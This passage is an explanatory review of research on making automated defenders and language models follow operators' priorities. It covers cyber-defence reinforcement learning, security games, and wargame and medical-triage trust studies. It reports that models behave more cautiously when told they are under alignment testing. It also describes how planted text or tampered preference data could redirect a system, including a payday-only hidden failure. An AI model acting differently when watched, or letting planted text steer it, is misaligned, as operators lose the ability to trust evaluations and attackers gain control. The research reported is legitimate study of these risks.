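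The basic network has 16 machines, including an operational server and the authentication, database and web servers. The attacker and the defender each take one action per step for 200 steps. The attacker looks for weak machines, breaks in, gains more privileges and then disrupts services. In the main tests, the attacker moves through the network at random and attacks the three critical servers. The defender can monitor a machine, remove malicious software, restore the machine or set up decoys, which are fake services that attract attackers.

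The researchers first trained the defender on the challenge's usual kind of reward. At each step it receives

reward = −0.1 × (*h* − 1) − *s* − *b* − 10 × *m*

where *h* is the number of ordinary machines the attacker holds and *s* is the number of servers. The value of *b* is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and *m* is 1 if the attacker disrupts one. The best possible reward is 0. If the attacker holds three ordinary machines and one server and the defender restores a machine, the reward for that step is −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2.

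Mujtaba and colleagues removed the three critical servers from this reward to study it separately from the security goals. The trained defender protected the operational server but not the other three, which suffered as much harm as they did under a program that only watched. A real developer would be unlikely to leave the authentication server out of the reward, so the improvements in the study are probably larger than an operator could expect in practice. The study is a better test of whether someone can add a priority to a defender trained without it.

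### Mixing two policies

The method is called policy shaping. It combines the trained policy with a second policy built from the operator's priority:

policy = (1 − *α*) × trained policy + *α* × priority policy

When *α* is 0, the defender follows its training. When *α* is 1, it follows only the priority.

To build the priority policy, the program scores each action by how much damage to the relevant servers it would prevent or repair in the next step. It then uses the distance formula from comparative regression to calculate the distance *d* between that score and the highest possible score. An action's probability is *e*⁻ᵈ divided by the total of *e*⁻ᵈ for all the actions, so the actions with scores closest to the highest possible score are the most likely.

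The numbers in this example are invented. The attacker is in the database, the priority is confidentiality, and the target is 6.

| Action | Score | Distance | *e*⁻ᵈ | Trained policy | Priority policy | Mixture, *α* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the database | 6 | 0 | 1.000 | 5% | 88% | 46% |
| Remove the malicious software from it | 4 | 2 | 0.135 | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Restore the operational server | 0 | 6 | 0.002 | 85% | 0% | 43% |

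For the first action, the mixture raises the database's chance of rescue from 5% to about 46% (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 88%).

The mixture in effect picks one of the two policies at random. Removing the malicious software might be the best compromise, because it helps the database without taking it offline, but mixing the policies hardly changes the probability of that action. An action's probability in the mixture can never exceed the higher of its probabilities in the two policies. An operator who wants a compromise will therefore sometimes get one extreme and sometimes the other.

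The scale of the scores also matters, because whoever sets it decides how strictly the program follows the priority. If the same three actions scored 1, 0.67 and 0 against a target of 1, their order would be the same, but the priority policy would restore the database only 48% of the time and the operational server 18% of the time.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, had tried the same formula on programs trained to win points in ten text adventure games. Classifiers read each possible action and estimated whether it involved, for example, killing or deception. With *α* at 0.5, the programs' share of the available points fell from 30% to 16%, and ethical violations fell from 162% of a random player's total to about 100%. With *α* at 1, killing fell to half the random player's level, but the programs no longer scored more points than the random player. The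 method could also increase violations, so it will apply bad priorities as well as good ones.

### Switching only after an attack

At a fixed *α*, the defender keeps attending to the critical servers even when nobody is attacking them. The 2026 study therefore adds an adaptive rule that sets *α* to 1 when the defender sees that the attacker has disrupted a server relevant to the priority, and to 0 otherwise. An operator can easily understand and predict this rule, but so can an attacker.

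The rule takes effect one step late, because the defender notices a disruption to the database only at the step after it happens. Until then, it is still following its original training. One step may do little harm when the goal is availability, because the service comes back, but when the goal is confidentiality, nobody can take back bank details that the attacker has copied. The harm formula doesn't reflect this difference, because it counts every step of disruption equally.

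Earlier results from Cadet and colleagues suggest that acting sooner would be better. Their trained defender allowed an average of 99 successful disruptions per attack. A version that had to respond as soon as it found signs of a break-in allowed 29, and one that also set up decoys beforehand allowed 2. Mujtaba and colleagues likewise suggest raising *α* at the first signs of a break-in instead of waiting for a disruption.

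### What the scores count

The study's alignment score is the share of steps in which the defender chooses an action that serves the priority. The study reports harm separately, weighting confidentiality at 0.6 and each of the other goals at 0.2. These are the results for confidentiality on the 16-machine network, against the attacker who wanders towards the critical servers.

| Defender | Alignment score | Reward | Harm |
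|---|---|---|---|
| Only watches | 0.00 | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Trained policy, *α* = 0 | 0.00 | −588 | 0.61 |
| Mixture, *α* = 0.5 | 0.53 | −991 | 0.29 |
| Priority policy, *α* = 1 | 1.00 | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive rule | 0.52 | −970 | 0.28 |

The priority policy serves confidentiality at every step, but it earns even less reward than the program that only watches. Raising *α* from 0 to 0.5 lowers the reward by about 400 points, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by about a further 2,660.

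The trained policy scores 0 and the priority policy scores 1, so the adaptive rule's score of 0.52 probably means that the switch was on for about half of the steps. It does not mean that the rule was half as effective. The rule reduced harm almost as much as the priority policy did, and it lost about 380 points of reward, compared with 3,060 for the priority policy.

It is harder to show that the adaptive rule is better than the simple mixture. Mujtaba and colleagues report average alignment scores of about 0.52 for the rule and 0.51 for the mixture, but in their detailed results the mixture is level or slightly ahead. Harm and reward are also nearly the same in the table. The rule has a clearer advantage against other attackers. Against one who knows the network and heads straight for the servers that matter for confidentiality, harm was 0.17 with the rule and 0.28 with the mixture, and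 the rule also earned more reward. Against an attacker who ignored the critical servers, the rule lost almost no points, whereas the mixture lost about 75.

The harm that remains comes largely from servers outside the chosen goal. A defender that puts confidentiality first guards the authentication server and the database, leaving the web server exposed. One that puts integrity first leaves the database exposed, and the database counts for twice as much as the web server in the measure of overall harm. With integrity as the priority, the adaptive rule therefore reduced overall harm only from 0.61 to 0.54, even though damage to integrity fell to nearly zero within 20 steps. This result is what an operator who cares most about integrity asked for, but it looks like a failure on a measure weighted towards confidentiality.

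### Retraining on larger networks

An alternative is to retrain the defender with a bonus for every action that serves the priority. On 16 machines, this worked better than the adaptive rule. With the largest bonus, the average alignment score was about 0.91. When the priority was confidentiality, harm was as low as with the priority policy, and the reward was −723, only 135 points below the original defender's.

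The researchers then repeated the test on larger networks, with more critical servers and longer attacks.

| Machines | Retrained for confidentiality | Retrained for integrity | Retrained for availability | Adaptive rule, all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| 31 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.51–0.52 |
| 46 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 61 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

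Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus becomes too rare to learn from as the number of possible actions grows, from 178 on the smallest network to 673 on the largest. They used the same learning settings for the retrained defenders as for the original, so retraining with better-tuned settings might give better results. The mixing method also needed a new policy trained for each network size, but it avoids retraining for each priority.

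The alignment scores make part of the collapse look worse than it was. On 61 machines, the defender retrained for confidentiality scored 0.06 but reduced harm from 0.61 to 0.35, close to the adaptive rule's 0.32. It must have achieved most of that reduction with a few well-timed actions or with actions that the score doesn't count. The collapse was real for availability, where the retrained defender left harm at 0.61 and the adaptive rule cut it to 0.08.

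With that protection, however, the adaptive rule's reward fell to −17,074, compared with −2,358 for the original defender and −9,248 for the program that only watched. By the measure used in training, the rest of the network would have done better with no defence at all. Protecting availability lowers the reward more than pursuing the other goals does, because availability depends on all three kinds of critical server. An operator who asked for availability on a large network would need to see the size of this loss before the attack, because the rule doesn't limit what the defender may give up.

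### The missing operator

The researchers in the 2026 study did not ask any human operators what they preferred. The priorities are three standard security goals, the target is always the maximum for one of them, and the researchers chose the weights for measuring harm. They leave learning from human feedback and combining several goals to future work. The study therefore shows that a program can apply a stated priority, but not that the result matches any person's decisions. This gap is serious because, according to Kitware, the second phase of In the Moment aims to hand over decisions with no human supervising.

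The method also can't yet represent the choice in the payroll example. Its availability score counts only disruption by the attacker. When the defender takes a server offline to restore it, the only penalty is a fixed 1 point in the reward, whether the server is the payroll database on payday or a spare machine at night. Changing *α* doesn't change that penalty. The 2020 planner could represent the choice, because its users can set the penalty for each response.

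A system can infer priorities from what experts do. *ARM-IRL* (2025) uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn the weight of each priority from experts' control actions in power and communication networks, instead of fixing the weights in advance. The learned measure helped restore critical power supplies faster than conventional reinforcement learning did, but faster recovery does not show that the measure matches a particular operator's priorities.

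Researchers could use more direct probes of the trade-off. They could ask an operator how many minutes of payroll downtime she would accept to prevent one minute of an attacker's access to staff bank details, first on an ordinary day and then on payday. They could use her answers to set the planner's penalty for each restore, then compare its choices with hers on attacks new to both.

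## What changes when an opponent reacts to the machine's priorities?

A defence program could match the operator's choices on every new attack and still serve her badly, because a real attacker who works out which server she cares about most also knows which one she is likely to leave exposed. The simulated attackers that Mujtaba and colleagues used can't learn the defender's priorities, since they follow fixed rules.

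### A correct ranking and a bad decision

Suppose a company has one response team, which can guard either the payroll database or the web server each night. The operator counts the loss of the database as 6 and the loss of the web server as 4. An attack on the guarded system does no harm, and an attack on the other one causes the full loss.

A machine that followed her ranking would guard the database every night. An attacker who noticed this would strike the web server, and she would lose 4. She does better if the machine picks a server at random each night, favouring the database. If it guards the database on a share *p* of nights, she loses an average of 6 × (1 − *p*) from a strike on the database and 4 × *p* from a strike on the web server. These losses are equal when *p* is 60%, and her expected loss is then 2.4 whichever server the attacker strikes.

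To find that share, the machine needs accurate values. The table compares the correct values with a bare ranking and with two faulty measurements.

| What the machine has | Nights guarding the database | Loss if he strikes the database | Loss if he strikes the web server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her ranking only | 100% | 0 | 4.0 |
| 6 and 4 (correct) | 60% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
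| 8 and 2 | 80% | 1.2 | 3.2 |

An attacker who watches the machine will choose the larger loss in each row. Values of 8 and 2 rank the servers as the operator does, but she can lose more with them than with equal values, which don't rank the servers at all. Against an opponent, the machine therefore needs the ratio between her values for the two servers. The drone's decision engine only ranks actions, and attribute scores have no units, so neither could supply that ratio.

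If the danger were a hardware fault, equally likely to hit either server, the machine should guard the database every night. The average loss would be 2, compared with 2.4 if it guarded the database on 60% of nights. The operator's preferences are the same whether the threat is a fault or an attacker. They rank outcomes, such as losing the web server, but the machine has to choose an action, and the attacker's response helps determine which outcome follows.

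Choosing at random leaves the database unguarded on four nights in ten, and a strike on one of those nights causes the full loss of 6. The operator would then have to explain to staff whose bank details had leaked why the machine had sent the team elsewhere. If she would have guarded the database every night herself, a case-by-case comparison would also count the unguarded nights against the machine, although its policy serves her better than her own habit would.

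### Committing first against an opponent who watches

The 60% guard protects the operator against an attacker who wants to hurt her as much as possible, but most attackers have aims of their own. Researchers model this situation as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) names two programs that use the model, ARMOR at Los Angeles airport and IRIS at the US Federal Air Marshals. The defender commits to the odds of guarding each target rather than to a fixed timetable, and the attacker learns those odds through surveillance.

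Suppose the attacker wants the web server so that he can infect its visitors. A successful strike on it is worth 8 to him, and one on the database is worth 2.

| Nights guarding the database | His expected gain from the database | His expected gain from the web server | He strikes | Operator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0 | Database | 6.0 |
| 15% | 1.7 | 1.2 | Database | 5.1 |
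| 25% | 1.5 | 2.0 | Web server | 1.0 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 4.8 | Web server | 2.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 8.0 | Web server | 4.0 |

The opponent switches targets when the team guards the database on 20% of nights, so the operator does best by having it guarded slightly more often than that. The opponent still prefers the web server, but the team is there almost 80% of the time, and the operator's expected loss is only about 0.8.

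To get this result, she must stick to a plan she would like to abandon. Once she knows he will strike the web server, she would rather guard it every night. But if he expected that, he would strike the database. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that a defender can gain by committing to something other than her best reply, because the commitment can lead the attacker to choose a target that suits her better. The argument works only if he watches her for some time before acting.

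The defender may not know whether the attacker is watching. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* proves that, under certain conditions, the best strategy for her to commit to if he is watching is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, meaning it is part of a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its own alone. She can then defend each target with the same probability whether or not he is watching. The paper also finds that this often fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once, as many cyber attackers can.

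The best commitment is also fragile, because it is very close to the point at which the attacker changes his mind. Suppose the team guards the database on 21% of nights, and the attacker watches for nine nights and trusts what he sees. There is a 41% chance that he sees the team there at most once, decides the database is an easy target and attacks it. That risk raises the operator's expected loss to 2.43, slightly worse than with the 60% guard, which requires no knowledge of the attacker. If she guards the database on 35% of nights instead, the chance of this mistake falls to 12% and her expected loss to 1.70. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) reports the same weakness in randomly generated games with five targets. The standard commitment did very badly on average when the attacker had few observations, and a more robust one was just as easy to compute.

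### An opponent who misrepresents what he wants

The machine has to learn the attacker's values, and the obvious evidence is how he responds to different defences. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that an attacker can easily mislead such a machine by responding untruthfully.

In the example, the opponent could respond to every defence as if the database were worth 6 to him and the web server 4. The machine would then guard the database on 60% of nights, and he would strike the web server. This would triple both his expected gain, from about 1.6 to 4.8, and the operator's expected loss, from about 0.8 to 2.4.

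Gan and colleagues found that such lies normally lead the defender to a maximin strategy, the one that makes her worst possible result as good as it can be. Here that is the 60% guard. She could have calculated it from her own values alone, so learning about her opponent gained her nothing.

This is a reason to measure the operator's own values carefully. Using them keeps her expected loss at or below 2.4 against any attacker. Using an estimate of the attacker's values may reduce that loss, but it can also make it much larger. If he wants the database but pretends to want the web server until the team has moved there, the machine will be guarding the database on only about 20% of the nights when he strikes it. Her expected loss will then be 4.8.

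Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to how she will respond to anything she might learn, allowing for the chance that it is a lie. They give an efficient way to calculate the best such rule, and a rougher method for when the attacker's values are completely unknown. In their experiments, the defender did significantly better with either method than when she ignored the possibility of manipulation.

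### Corrupted preference data

An attacker may also tamper with the record of what the operator wants. Suppose a program has asked her in 100 varied cases which server she would protect, and she chose the database 60 times and the web server 40 times. The Bradley-Terry model, a common statistical method, turns these counts into values in the ratio of 6 to 4. If an intruder changes ten of the database answers to the web server, the counts become 50 and 50. The machine then guards each server half the time, and her average loss from a strike on the database rises from 2.4 to 3.

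Ten random errors would do much less harm. About six would fall on database answers and four on web server answers, so they would partly cancel out, leaving counts of 58 and 42. Her worst expected loss would rise only to 2.52. A method that handles ordinary inconsistency well may offer little protection against someone who chooses which answers to change. He might alter only the answers about payday, so that the model would pass every check on ordinary days but fail when he attacked on payday.

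Several defences offer partial protection. A digital signature on each answer reveals later changes, but not a misleading question that the operator answered honestly. Asking her a sample of the questions again would expose large changes. The program can also limit the influence of any single answer, as the map application RINAO does by assuming that 10% of marks are wrong. Many consistent false answers can still change the result, however. Showing the operator the result in terms she can judge also helps. If the program wrongly reports that she considers the two servers equally important, she can correct it before the team's next shift.

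Text in the prompt can change a language model's priorities, so an intruder may not need to alter the stored answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, measured the effect of adding a single sentence. Each of 20 recent models played a national leader and rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost each as low or high, which gives 32 combinations. The models rated each combination ten times with a sentence announcing a test of their alignment with human values, and ten times without it.

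The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and the average fell for every model. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on ratings for 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 of them, mainly because success and domestic support counted for less. After allowing for the lower and narrower range of ratings, Chupilkin found no clear evidence that the models as a group gave more weight to civilian victims.

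The sentence made these models more cautious, and nobody was attacking them. But if one line can reorder a model's priorities, an opponent who plants text in the reports the model reads might do the same for his own purposes. The result also matters for testing, because a model that matches its operator's priorities during an announced evaluation may apply different ones in use.

### Plans that only seem to anticipate the enemy

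A machine also has to predict how the enemy will respond, and it is hard to tell from its plans whether it can. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes CADET, an older program that turned a commander's outline into a detailed plan for a ground battle. Nine officers graded plans for five scenarios without knowing whether CADET or army staff had produced them. On a scale of 1 to 10, CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the officers felt that CADET's plans took too little account of the enemy.

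For each action, CADET looked up a likely enemy reaction in rules written by experts, then added a counteraction. If one unit had to pass through another's lines, for example, the program checked for enemy artillery in range, assumed that it would fire, and planned a response. It did not look ahead or compare alternative enemy moves, and it could not reason about deception. Kott and Ownby call its apparent foresight largely an illusion. Expert approval of a written plan is therefore weak evidence that the plan would work against an enemy who does something unexpected.

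### Experts and language models in the same crisis

A better test puts machines and experts through the same crisis and compares what they do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did this with 214 people from military, government, intelligence and academic backgrounds, in 48 teams. In the game, each team advised the US president during a confrontation with China near Taiwan. The teams first set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan a response. Three OpenAI models simulated teams in the same game, with 80 games for each set-up.

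The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. These counts probably overstate the agreement, because they include every action for which the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with only 48 human teams they could have missed real differences. A model and an expert could also choose an action about equally often but in different situations.

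In the experiment, the president's briefing ranked three priorities: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation. When Lamparth and colleagues added this list to the prompt, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to hold fire until fired upon. Shooting first may help protect American service members, so the models' responses didn't necessarily violate the list. But a president who included "avoid escalation" would hardly expect the list to make shooting more likely.

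Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath also made no significant difference to the actions the models chose for the team. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) found that giving leaders "dove" or "hawk" personalities did change how often war broke out in a simpler game between two invented countries. The model there played individual leaders in an open-ended game, which may leave more room for personality than simulating a committee that picks from a list.

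The opponent in the expert comparison did not react. The researchers assigned China's behaviour at random, and a team's first decision had no effect on what happened next. The experiment can show whether models share experts' tendencies, but not whether they foresee an enemy's reply as well as experts do.

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game in which the opponent reacted. In December 2023, a committee of human players and a committee simulated by GPT-4 each managed a crisis over Taiwan against the same human team playing China. The human committee threatened force, imposed wide sanctions and sent escorts through the strait. The GPT-4 committee mostly tried to calm the crisis. The China team backed down against the humans, but when it faced GPT-4 it attacked two Taiwanese island groups in preparation for an invasion.

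This fits the lesson of the two servers, since a preference for peace is not enough to identify the action that will keep it. But the evidence comes from a single game without a proper control, in which Americans played China and the China team was not fully separated from the human committee's discussions. Jaffer and Jones also report that GPT-4 largely kept the priorities it had set at the start, while the humans shifted theirs towards longer-term goals. A machine with a stored set of priorities could have the same weakness.

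### More recent studies

All of that evidence comes from models released by 2024. Most of the later studies cover newer models, but none puts models and national-security experts in the same role.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question, although its human players were groups of American MBA students. The groups represented countries and organisations in four crises, and six models received the same briefings and lists of actions. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the opening round and 16% to 33% of the time in the next. Each decision had three to six options, so random choice would match the students about 17% to 33% of the time. Agreement fell partly because a wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement, had only one round. Disagreement with the students also doesn't necessarily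 mean that a model chose wrongly.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT 4.0, an older model, played Russia against fifteen defence attachés and other military representatives from NATO countries. The prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions and penalised escalation. The machine kept up coherent pressure through legal claims, export cuts and deniable operations at sea, but experts on Russia found it too rational, with none of the nuclear threats or sudden, disproportionate moves they would expect. The prompt raised the defence ministry's weight by 0.1 if NATO used force, but such changes made little difference, and participants felt that the pressure sometimes came regardless of what they did. Numerical weights in a prompt may therefore fail to produce a believable reaction, and a defender who practised against this machine would be preparing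 for an unusually cautious Russia.

Newer models often give inconsistent answers. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models and asked every version of each question five times. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The answers also depended on which country the model was advising, with nuclear options making up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines, but an operator would need to know whether the machine was applying her priorities or priorities it associated with her country. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison and recommend collecting experts'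 answers to the same scenarios.

How aggressively models play seems to depend heavily on the game's design. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which simulated nations chose among 27 actions over 14 days, and every model escalated at first. By contrast, when League and Dawson simulated a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), their AI players initially avoided war.

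In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play nuclear crises against each other, with both sides moving at the same time. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of the 21 games. No people played, so the figure doesn't show that the models were more aggressive than experts would have been. Payne also writes that Lamparth and colleagues' earlier comparison with experts found models significantly more aggressive than people. Lamparth and colleagues claim only that models can be, and they found no clear pattern after the weapon misfired.

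Payne's most useful finding for an operator is that deadlines changed how the models played. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, and a model that had seemed passive became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at the deadline. Each model played only 12 games against its rivals, so the exact percentages mean little. But an operator who tests a machine in unhurried exercises may not learn much about how it will act when there is no time to ask her.

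## Do people trust a machine that shares their priorities?

A machine that followed its operator's priorities under a deadline would still save no time if she refused to let it act. In the Moment (ITM) therefore also tests whether people are more willing to hand over decisions to a machine that decides as they do. In the programme's latest evaluation, military medical staff strongly preferred such a machine to one with no profile, but it is much less clear whether the machine they preferred would treat patients better.

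### The evaluation with military medical staff

Jennifer McVay, who leads ITM's evaluation team, was due to present the results at the Military Health System Research Symposium on 5 August 2026. MHSRS's *Breakout Sessions* (2026) lists her 15-minute talk for that day, in a session on robotics and human-machine teaming. The symposium had opened in Kissimmee, Florida, two days earlier, according to the Military Health System's *Top military health official kicks off annual symposium* (2026). The results are in slides, which leave out many details that a journal would require.

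McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. Of these, 52 were combat medics, and most of the others were emergency medical technicians, nurses and physician assistants. The results cover only 64 of the 75, and the researchers don't explain what happened to the other 11. Even if all 11 were combat medics, combat medics would still make up 41 of the 64.

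Each participant first took the team's four-attribute assessment. The researchers then chose the alignment targets closest to and furthest from the participant's profile. A machine set to the closest target made the aligned decisions, one set to the furthest made the misaligned decisions, and a baseline machine had no target. Participants read the machines' decisions, rated their trust in each decision-maker, and had to say whether they would rather delegate to the aligned machine or the baseline. "Aligned" here seems to mean the best match available, which may still have differed from the participant's profile.

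The experiment works only if the aligned and baseline machines decide differently. McVay and colleagues report that aligned machines matched their targets significantly better than the baseline did on each of the four attributes, on several pairs of attributes, and on four-attribute targets taken from real participants. The advantage held across different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek. According to the slides, the difference between the aligned and baseline machines was greater than the variation in people's own scores. Participants may therefore have faced an easier choice than they would between two colleagues.

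| What participants did | Responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rated trust, machines aligned on one attribute | 189 | Correlation with alignment *r* = 0.22 |
| Rated trust, machines aligned on several attributes | 256 | Correlation with alignment *r* = 0.23 |
| Chose between the aligned and baseline machines | 256 | 85% chose the aligned machine; odds ratio 2.75 |

### How a weak correlation fits with an 85% majority

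A correlation lies between −1 and 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. Squaring 0.22 and 0.23 gives 4.8% and 5.3%, so alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The rest comes from other things, such as how trusting a medic is in general, which cases she saw, and chance.

Both correlations fall short of even DARPA's first-phase target of 0.3, but they are imprecise. Even if the 189 ratings behind the first correlation were independent, it could lie anywhere between about 0.08 and 0.35. The ratings were not fully independent, because each participant gave about three of them.

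A correlation can be weak even when the majority is large, because it mixes ratings from many people, and some people trust every machine more than other people do. In a forced choice, each person compares two machines by her own standard. These invented ratings, out of 10, show how much that can matter.

| | Trust in the aligned machine | Trust in the baseline machine |
|---|---|---|
| Medic 1 | 9 | 8 |
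| Medic 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Medic 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Medic 4 | 3 | 2 |

All four medics prefer the aligned machine, so each would choose it if forced to pick one. Yet across the eight ratings, the correlation between alignment and trust is only 0.22, because trust varies far more between medics than between the two machines for any one medic. Medic 1 trusts even the baseline machine more than medic 3 trusts the aligned one. Subtracting each medic's average rating first would raise the correlation to 1.

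If people didn't differ in how generously they rate, 85% would be surprisingly high. Suppose one medic rates an aligned machine, another rates a baseline machine, and the ratings follow bell curves. With a correlation (*r*) of 0.22, the aligned machine would get the higher rating only about 62% of the time. Participants therefore probably varied a lot in how generously they rated, or found the difference clearer when they compared two machines directly. McVay and colleagues don't explain how they calculated *r*, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

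The majority is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 85% covers all 256 choices, participants chose the aligned machine about 218 times. Even if each participant's four choices counted as one observation, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points.

But a forced choice doesn't record how strong the preference is, or whether the medic trusts either machine enough to use it. Medic 4 would count towards the 85% even though she gives the aligned machine only 3 out of 10. She might much prefer to decide herself.

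Overall, the odds of choosing the aligned machine were 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. The odds ratio of 2.75 means that the odds became 2.75 times as high when the alignment measure rose by one unit. A medic with a two-in-three chance of choosing the aligned machine has odds of 2 to 1. A one-unit rise would increase them to 5.5 to 1, a chance of about 85%. McVay and colleagues don't define the unit. The effect is large if one unit is a typical difference between participants, but much more modest if it is the full range from no match to a perfect match.

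### Was it the match, or just a better machine?

Medics may have chosen the aligned machine partly because most of them disliked the baseline's priorities. Language models have default priorities even when nobody gives them a target. Suppose 80% of medics would keep searching for more casualties, while the baseline machine always stays with the patients it has. A machine set to keep searching would then be chosen about 80% of the time, even if nobody had measured any medic's preferences.

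A stricter test would offer each medic a machine set to her own profile and another set to a colleague's. The colleague would choose between the same two machines. If each chose the machine set to their own profile, the general popularity of one machine could not explain both choices.

The misaligned machine is close to such a control, and the trust correlations seem to include it. But McVay and colleagues report forced choices only between the aligned machine and the baseline. The odds ratio is somewhat reassuring, because participants chose the aligned machine more often when the match was closer. This would be expected if their own priorities mattered, but it could also happen if the people who matched best were those with the most common priorities.

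### SoarTech's mixed results

SoarTech's studies for the same programme give weaker support. In its 32-person trial, participants used written and virtual-reality scenarios to judge machines built to match 14 to 16 different targets. Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust for either lives saved or quality of life. A trial of this size could easily miss a correlation of about 0.2, so this result doesn't contradict the later evaluation.

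The team then changed several things at once. It shortened the scenarios, added the estimates of injury severity, and showed participants the options the decision-maker had rejected as well as those it had chosen. The aligned machines also behaved less like the baseline than before. This time, alignment predicted trust and willingness to delegate for lives saved, but the results for quality of life were weak or inconsistent. When the team rescored the same answers with population calibration, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The result for lives saved is more convincing because it didn't depend on the rescoring.

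Participants saw only the decisions, without explanations or alignment scores, and SoarTech did not tell them whether a person or a machine had made each one. Cohn and colleagues argue that any variation in trust could therefore be attributed to alignment rather than to the scenarios or familiarity with the system. This goes too far, because the machines' decisions also differ in ways that any medic might care about. A machine that scores high on lives saved tries to save more patients, so it may look better at the job. If most participants also scored high, the machines most aligned with them would also tend to look more skilled. The medics who score low are therefore the most informative. If they put more trust in a machine that treats the most critical patient first, even at the cost of other lives, apparent skill is a less likely explanation.

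*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, published online in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* on 28 October 2025, also reports a positive result, and its title states the main finding. It too deals with medical triage and may draw on some of ITM's own experiments, so it can't safely be counted as independent confirmation.

### The British trial

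The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) trialled ITM's equipment and methods with military medics in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes sessions at Merville Barracks in Colchester and Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. The trial covered merit focus, affiliation focus, quality of life and the number of lives saved, so it combined attributes from both of ITM's measuring teams.

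The researchers measured participants' priorities with desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Participants reviewed the decisions of a lead "medic" whose priorities were aligned or misaligned with their own, and decided whether they trusted the medic enough to delegate to them. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Dstl published its account in March 2026 without results, so the trial is not yet evidence for or against the hypothesis.

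Hiding the machine's identity separates the effect of shared priorities from people's opinions about AI. A medic who dislikes all AI might reject an aligned machine for reasons unrelated to its decisions. But in real use she will know she is delegating to a machine. Her trust in an unnamed "medic" may also rest on assumptions about training, experience and responsibility that she wouldn't make about a program. Researchers could measure the effect of knowing by showing the same decisions to two groups and telling only one of them that a machine had made them.

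### Agreeing on the decision and agreeing on the reasons

The military trials measure agreement by comparing decisions, but two decision-makers can choose the same patient for different reasons. Suppose a medic treats a soldier from her own unit before a stranger because she feels a duty to her unit, and a machine picks the same soldier only because he is more likely to survive. The machine would disagree with her if the stranger had the better chance.

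Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated the two kinds of agreement in an online study that DARPA partly funded. The 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisors. In one, the user had to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who valued kindness above achievement, the advisors differed like this:

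| Agrees with the person's values on | Advice in the birthday dilemma | Share of choices, all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go, because being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go, because it will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home, because a lasting friendship doesn't require you to overextend yourself | 40% |

When participants chose which advisor to ask about a similar dilemma, they most often picked the one that had used their values to argue for the opposite decision. This suggests that people don't always want an advisor that repeats their own view. They may find it more useful to hear a case for the alternative in terms they accept. A related question that McVay and colleagues list for future research is whether ITM's agents could help decision-makers understand trade-offs and see which alternatives might work better.

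However, Park and colleagues inferred what each participant would do in a dilemma from which of two values that person had scored higher, without asking them directly. Some participants may have chosen the "opposite" advice because it was what they would have decided anyway. ITM's assessment is more direct because it uses people's choices in triage scenarios.

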